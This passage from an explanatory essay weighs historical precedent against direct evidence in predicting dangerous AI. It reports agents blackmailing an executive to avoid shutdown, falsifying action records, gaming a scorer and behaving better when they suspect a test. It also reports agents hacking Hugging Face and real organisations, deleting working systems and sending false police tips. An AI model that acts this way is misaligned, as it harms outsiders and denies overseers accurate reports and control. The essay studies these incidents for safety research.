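Each model then answered 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions. One was a bad action that an AI with almost any hidden goal might find useful, such as avoiding shutdown. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model picked the bad action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions, but not those in the second.

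| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples made a large difference, even in situations they didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model answering at random would pick the bad action half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% may mean only that neither model had a consistent preference. The extra bad examples also made no difference in the second group of questions.

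Companies train models further before releasing them, so Tice and colleagues gave all four the same training as assistants. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The model with extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because early exposure to bad conduct makes it easier to train away. Other ways of adding the bad examples had lasting ill effects, so people who write about dangerous AI can't be sure their warnings are harmless.

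Choosing between two printed options is very different from acting. The experiment also varied only the text about AI, so we don't know whether a model trained on more accounts of palace coups would be more likely to take part in one.

### From bad code to bad character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The retrained model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which sometimes included the claim that AI should enslave humans. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected and about 6% of the time on a broader set. The original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer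 security class.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this by treating an AI assistant as a character. A model that can continue any kind of text has to represent many kinds of people, much as a novelist does. Later training settles which of them the assistant resembles. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious, so training on such examples makes malicious characters more probable. Someone who writes insecure code because a teacher asked for it is only being helpful, so training on those examples doesn't have the same effect.

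The same reasoning applies to harmless quirks. After researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s.

Marks and colleagues also describe research on retrained versions of GPT-4o that found a pattern of internal activity that also appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. The model misbehaved more when researchers strengthened the pattern and less when they weakened it. These experiments provide the kind of fact about the target that Norton wanted, because they tested AI directly instead of relying on its resemblance to something else.

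### Characters and rewards

Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic writes that "human-like behavior appears to be the default" in its systems. One Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

In another example, researchers started a Claude model's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the phrase with "making paperclips". Its training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. But writing about AI risk often features a dangerous AI that makes paperclips, and the model could have drawn on that character.

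If this account is right, dangerous AI would tend to have familiar human faults, such as ambition or resentment, and human precedents would be more useful than they first appear. But the account is hard to refute, because it can explain both humanlike and unhumanlike behaviour. AI systems make mistakes that no educated person would, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Marks and colleagues attribute these to a model imitating a person badly. They may be right, but the account needs support from more specific predictions.

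Training by reward might also produce behaviour that isn't copied from humans. Programs have learned to play Go better than any human through reward alone, without imitating human games. Marks and colleagues imagine a company that rewards a chatbot for keeping users talking. The system might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. None of the characters would have the goal of keeping users talking, so studying their personalities would not reveal it.

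An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 hints that an assistant's preferences can affect text even when the assistant isn't speaking. Researchers gave the model a text in which a person tosses a coin to decide between a task the model usually prefers and one it usually avoids, then had it continue the person's words. The model made the coin land on the side for the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Before its training as an assistant, the model had generally given the two sides about equal chances.

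OpenAI disclosed a more worrying case on 18 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, an OpenAI agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the cause was training meant to help models resist hidden instructions from outsiders. Hardly anyone would predict from human behaviour that teaching someone to resist manipulation would lead them to write programs to spy on email.

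Marks and colleagues expect their account to become less complete if companies do much more reward training. They add that such training grew substantially in 2025 and that they didn't notice the account's predictions getting worse.

### What agents have done

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which sixteen models from several developers carried out tasks for fictional companies. In one test, the agent read company emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. None of the models resorted to blackmail in a control version, where the agent faced no replacement and its goal didn't conflict with the company's.

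The agent was in much the same position as the officers Turanshah meant to purge, and it behaved as the instrumental convergence argument predicts. But thriller readers would also expect the affair to matter later in the story. A model that was only continuing the plot would make the same threat as one trying to stay in operation, so the test can't show which explanation is correct.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The Decoder initially reported that the agents were after the answers to the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then sent two of its staff and an outside researcher to examine the records at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different motive.

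Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. OpenAI meant them to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents had already worked out what to submit, but they wrote in their reasoning that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for getting the answer in a forbidden way. They attacked mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

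The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They took part because it might help with the scoring problem and because they tended to help one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. At least one called the activity malicious and did not take part. Agents had also falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, though METR found only small trials of this.

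METR's researchers had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that the agents made errors and may have described the attackers too charitably.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting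 harm.

AISI reported the uneventful runs too, so we can calculate rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The nine runs of Mythos 5 provide less evidence than nine independent cases would, because some agents found and used what an earlier agent had left online. Most of the 19 actions also came from one long effort by a single agent.

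Anthropic admitted on 9 October that its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and submitted a federal form against instructions (Cross, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, 2026). In another incident that month, a research company called Trajectory Labs asked roughly 40 agents for the answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents probed the website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the mathematics test, and posed as its employees, according to a Russian news report (AndreyEx, *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, 2026). Trajectory Labs said the agents were running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

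Systems in ordinary use misbehave as well. According to ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see to what they can do*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 conversations that users had posted online. It found 698 incidents in which an AI system acted against a user's intentions or hid what it had done. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over five months, while online discussion of the subject rose only 1.7-fold. The overall rise later levelled off, but serious incidents rose from 1.9 to 14.1 a month. People are more likely to post a conversation when something odd happens in it, so 698 in 183,000 is not the rate for ordinary use.

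### Revolt, cheating or a faulty product

Each of the four arguments from the past fits part of this record.

| Argument | What it leads us to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Made agents | Agents band together against their makers | Hundreds of agents cooperated against instructions, in pursuit of a score their makers had set |
| Unequal power | Agents harm whoever has something they can use | Agents attacked outsiders without any sign of hostility |
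| Evolution | Training for a result produces a different aim | Agents sought a passing score by forbidden means |
| Tools | People notice problems and tighten control | AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alarm; OpenAI noticed suspicious activity about a week after the attack on Hugging Face began |

The word "revolt" fits the agents' cooperation but not their aim. The Mamluks killed Turanshah to escape his authority. The agents at OpenAI wanted a good mark from the people in charge, so they accepted those people's authority in the most important respect. They also showed little concern for their own survival, one of the two subgoals Hinton expects, since some took part in experiments that ended their own runs. They did collect passwords and gain access to other computers, much as instrumental convergence predicts. Their willingness to help one another may also have come from training,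 because a researcher at OpenAI told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

METR's inquiry covers events only up to 13 July. Stuart Russell told an audience in November that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, and METR notes OpenAI's statement that the break-in there continued after that date. An agent that seizes its developer's computers is closer to revolt than one that attacks a third party, but it might still be doing so to get a better score.

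The July attack was more like cheating than rebellion. Students who can't answer an exam question may look for the mark scheme, and Volkswagen's engineers designed their cars to satisfy an emissions test. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because organised cheats and rebels need many of the same skills. The agents made plans together, recruited helpers, falsified records, and ignored a rule they understood. They might have used the same methods to gain control of something more valuable than a test score.

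Some security specialists see misbehaving AI agents as products that don't work properly. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* quotes Paul Cragg, the technology chief of a security company, who says that an agent "doesn't reliably understand the boundaries a human employee would take for granted". Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* similarly blames excessive permissions, failed infrastructure and flawed rewards, and rules out malice.

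In two of the smaller incidents, the AI agents seem to have had no purpose beyond their tasks. A man in Melbourne asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled a stranger's booking. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that deleted and rebuilt a working system to fix a routine bug, which cut off service for 13 hours.

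But a failure to understand boundaries can't explain the Hugging Face attack, because the agents wrote that they were crossing one. AISI's agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation either. A company can call all this a product fault, in the sense that it built the system and has to fix it. But the fault is a tendency to cheat, and after engineers block one way of cheating, the system may find another.

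We still don't know how training produced that tendency. The Decoder reported that METR had called for independent inquiries into the motives behind such incidents and how those motives arise from training. METR's own investigation of the July attack did not cover their origin. Without knowing this, we can't say whether the incidents share a cause or only look alike.

### What tests can and can't reveal

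Most of these incidents happened in artificial conditions. Testers gave the agents unusual freedom and very hard or impossible tasks, and in the Trajectory Labs tests, the agents were also told never to stop. Such tests are useful for finding out what an agent might do, but we can't infer from the results how often it would misbehave in an office.

A system may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. A system may therefore behave worse in real use than it does in tests.

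An agent can also mistake the real world for an exercise, and may then do things it would otherwise avoid. AISI doesn't yet know when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, but at least some agents can distinguish a test from the real world. When researchers moved the October experiment to a copy of Epoch AI's website, several agents noticed and went looking for the original.

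Results for one model are also a poor guide to the next. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of AISI's runs, while five other models never did. Advanced AI will presumably differ from these models more than they differ from one another.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out mathematically how far an agent's past behaviour determines what it will do in new conditions. It makes the generous assumptions that the agent is competent, always picks the action it expects to turn out best by a known measure, and correctly understands the effects of its actions in the setting where people have observed it.

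The main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of the patients observed so far, 40% have healthy blood pressure. B works for all of them and A works for half. Each treatment works for a third of the other patients. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that gives all of them healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose?

Among the 40% whose blood pressure was healthy anyway, B's success rate is higher by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to its overall advantage. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment once a drug has corrected their blood pressure. The AI might expect B to help all of them and A none, or the reverse, so its estimate of B's overall advantage could be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Without the observations, the range would be −1 to 1, but even with them the AI could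 still choose either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues proved a general condition for ruling a choice out. In a simple case, the new condition already held in a share *p* of past cases, whatever the agent chose, and one choice did better than another by an average of *g* in those cases. Observers can be certain that the agent won't make the worse choice only if

*p* × *g* > 1 − *p*

In the medical example, *p* × *g* is 0.2 and 1 − *p* is 0.6, so they can't be certain. To be certain with the same *g*, they would need more than two-thirds of past patients to have had healthy blood pressure.

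The condition that matters most for advanced AI is a real opportunity to escape human control for good. As far as anyone knows, no system has had one, so *p* is close to zero and past good behaviour can't rule out any response to one. Nor does bad behaviour in tests prove that a system would take the opportunity. Real systems should be harder to predict than the ones in the theorem, because we often don't know what they are trying to achieve.

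The theorem is only about certainty. A system that has behaved well in a thousand varied tests is still more likely to behave well in future than one that has cheated in two hundred of them. The theorem also covers only what we can learn from behaviour. Researchers who could read a system's goals from its internal activity might narrow the range of possible goals much further.

### Human attackers as a model

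Police and security services have long experience predicting what hostile people will do, and some researchers want to use their methods to detect AI systems that have escaped control. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists, including security engineers and investigators of weapons programmes and human rights abuses, about whether this would work. They conclude that it partly would, but warn that their own methods are exploratory and that nobody has validated them against a confirmed case. They also identify differences between AI and human attackers that limit the comparison, including an AI's goals, its speed and scale, and the difficulty of interpreting what goes on inside it.

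Some familiar signs of an AI are unreliable. An account that works for days without a break may belong to one, but an AI can easily imitate human working hours. The specialists had more confidence in behavior that would be odd in a person, such as doing far more than the task requires or using the skills of a government spy agency for a trivial purpose. Bollinger and colleagues published this in June 2026. Less than three weeks later, hundreds of AI agents broke into a company to find out how someone was marking their test.

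METR noticed another difference from human criminals. The agents went to great trouble to falsify the record of their actions, yet they discussed the falsification openly in their written reasoning. For now this makes AI misconduct easier to investigate, but developers can't count on it to last.

### When to prefer direct evidence

Direct evidence should outweigh precedent when researchers can repeat the situation they care about. Suppose precedents suggest a 5% chance that an agent will break the rules of a hard test, and we count them as 20 imaginary runs with one violation. AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5 had nine violations, so adding them raises the estimate to 10 ÷ 63, or 16%. After 1,000 runs with the same share of violations as AISI's, the estimate would be about 21%, and the precedents would hardly affect it.

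Suppose the same precedents also suggest a 5% chance that an AI would take lasting control if it could. Nobody has tested this, so there are no direct cases to weigh against the precedents, and the estimate keeps all their faults. The incidents of 2026 can still change it indirectly, because agents are more likely to knowingly break rules in a world where advanced AI is dangerous than in one where it is safe. Nobody has measured how large that difference is.

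Precedents are also useful for predicting people, who have changed much less than computers have. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, the people in charge of them check their work less carefully and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give away. Al-Salih did something similar when he let a few officials and officers run his state. The Ayyubids' history can help us predict how people would come to give an AI that much responsibility, but not what the AI would do with it.

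Researchers can also use history to design experiments. For example, they could test whether AI systems from rival developers would check one another, as the groups in a sultan's mixed army were meant to. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used what it had left for them. Researchers could put agents from rival companies in a similar situation and count how many report the offer and how many accept it.
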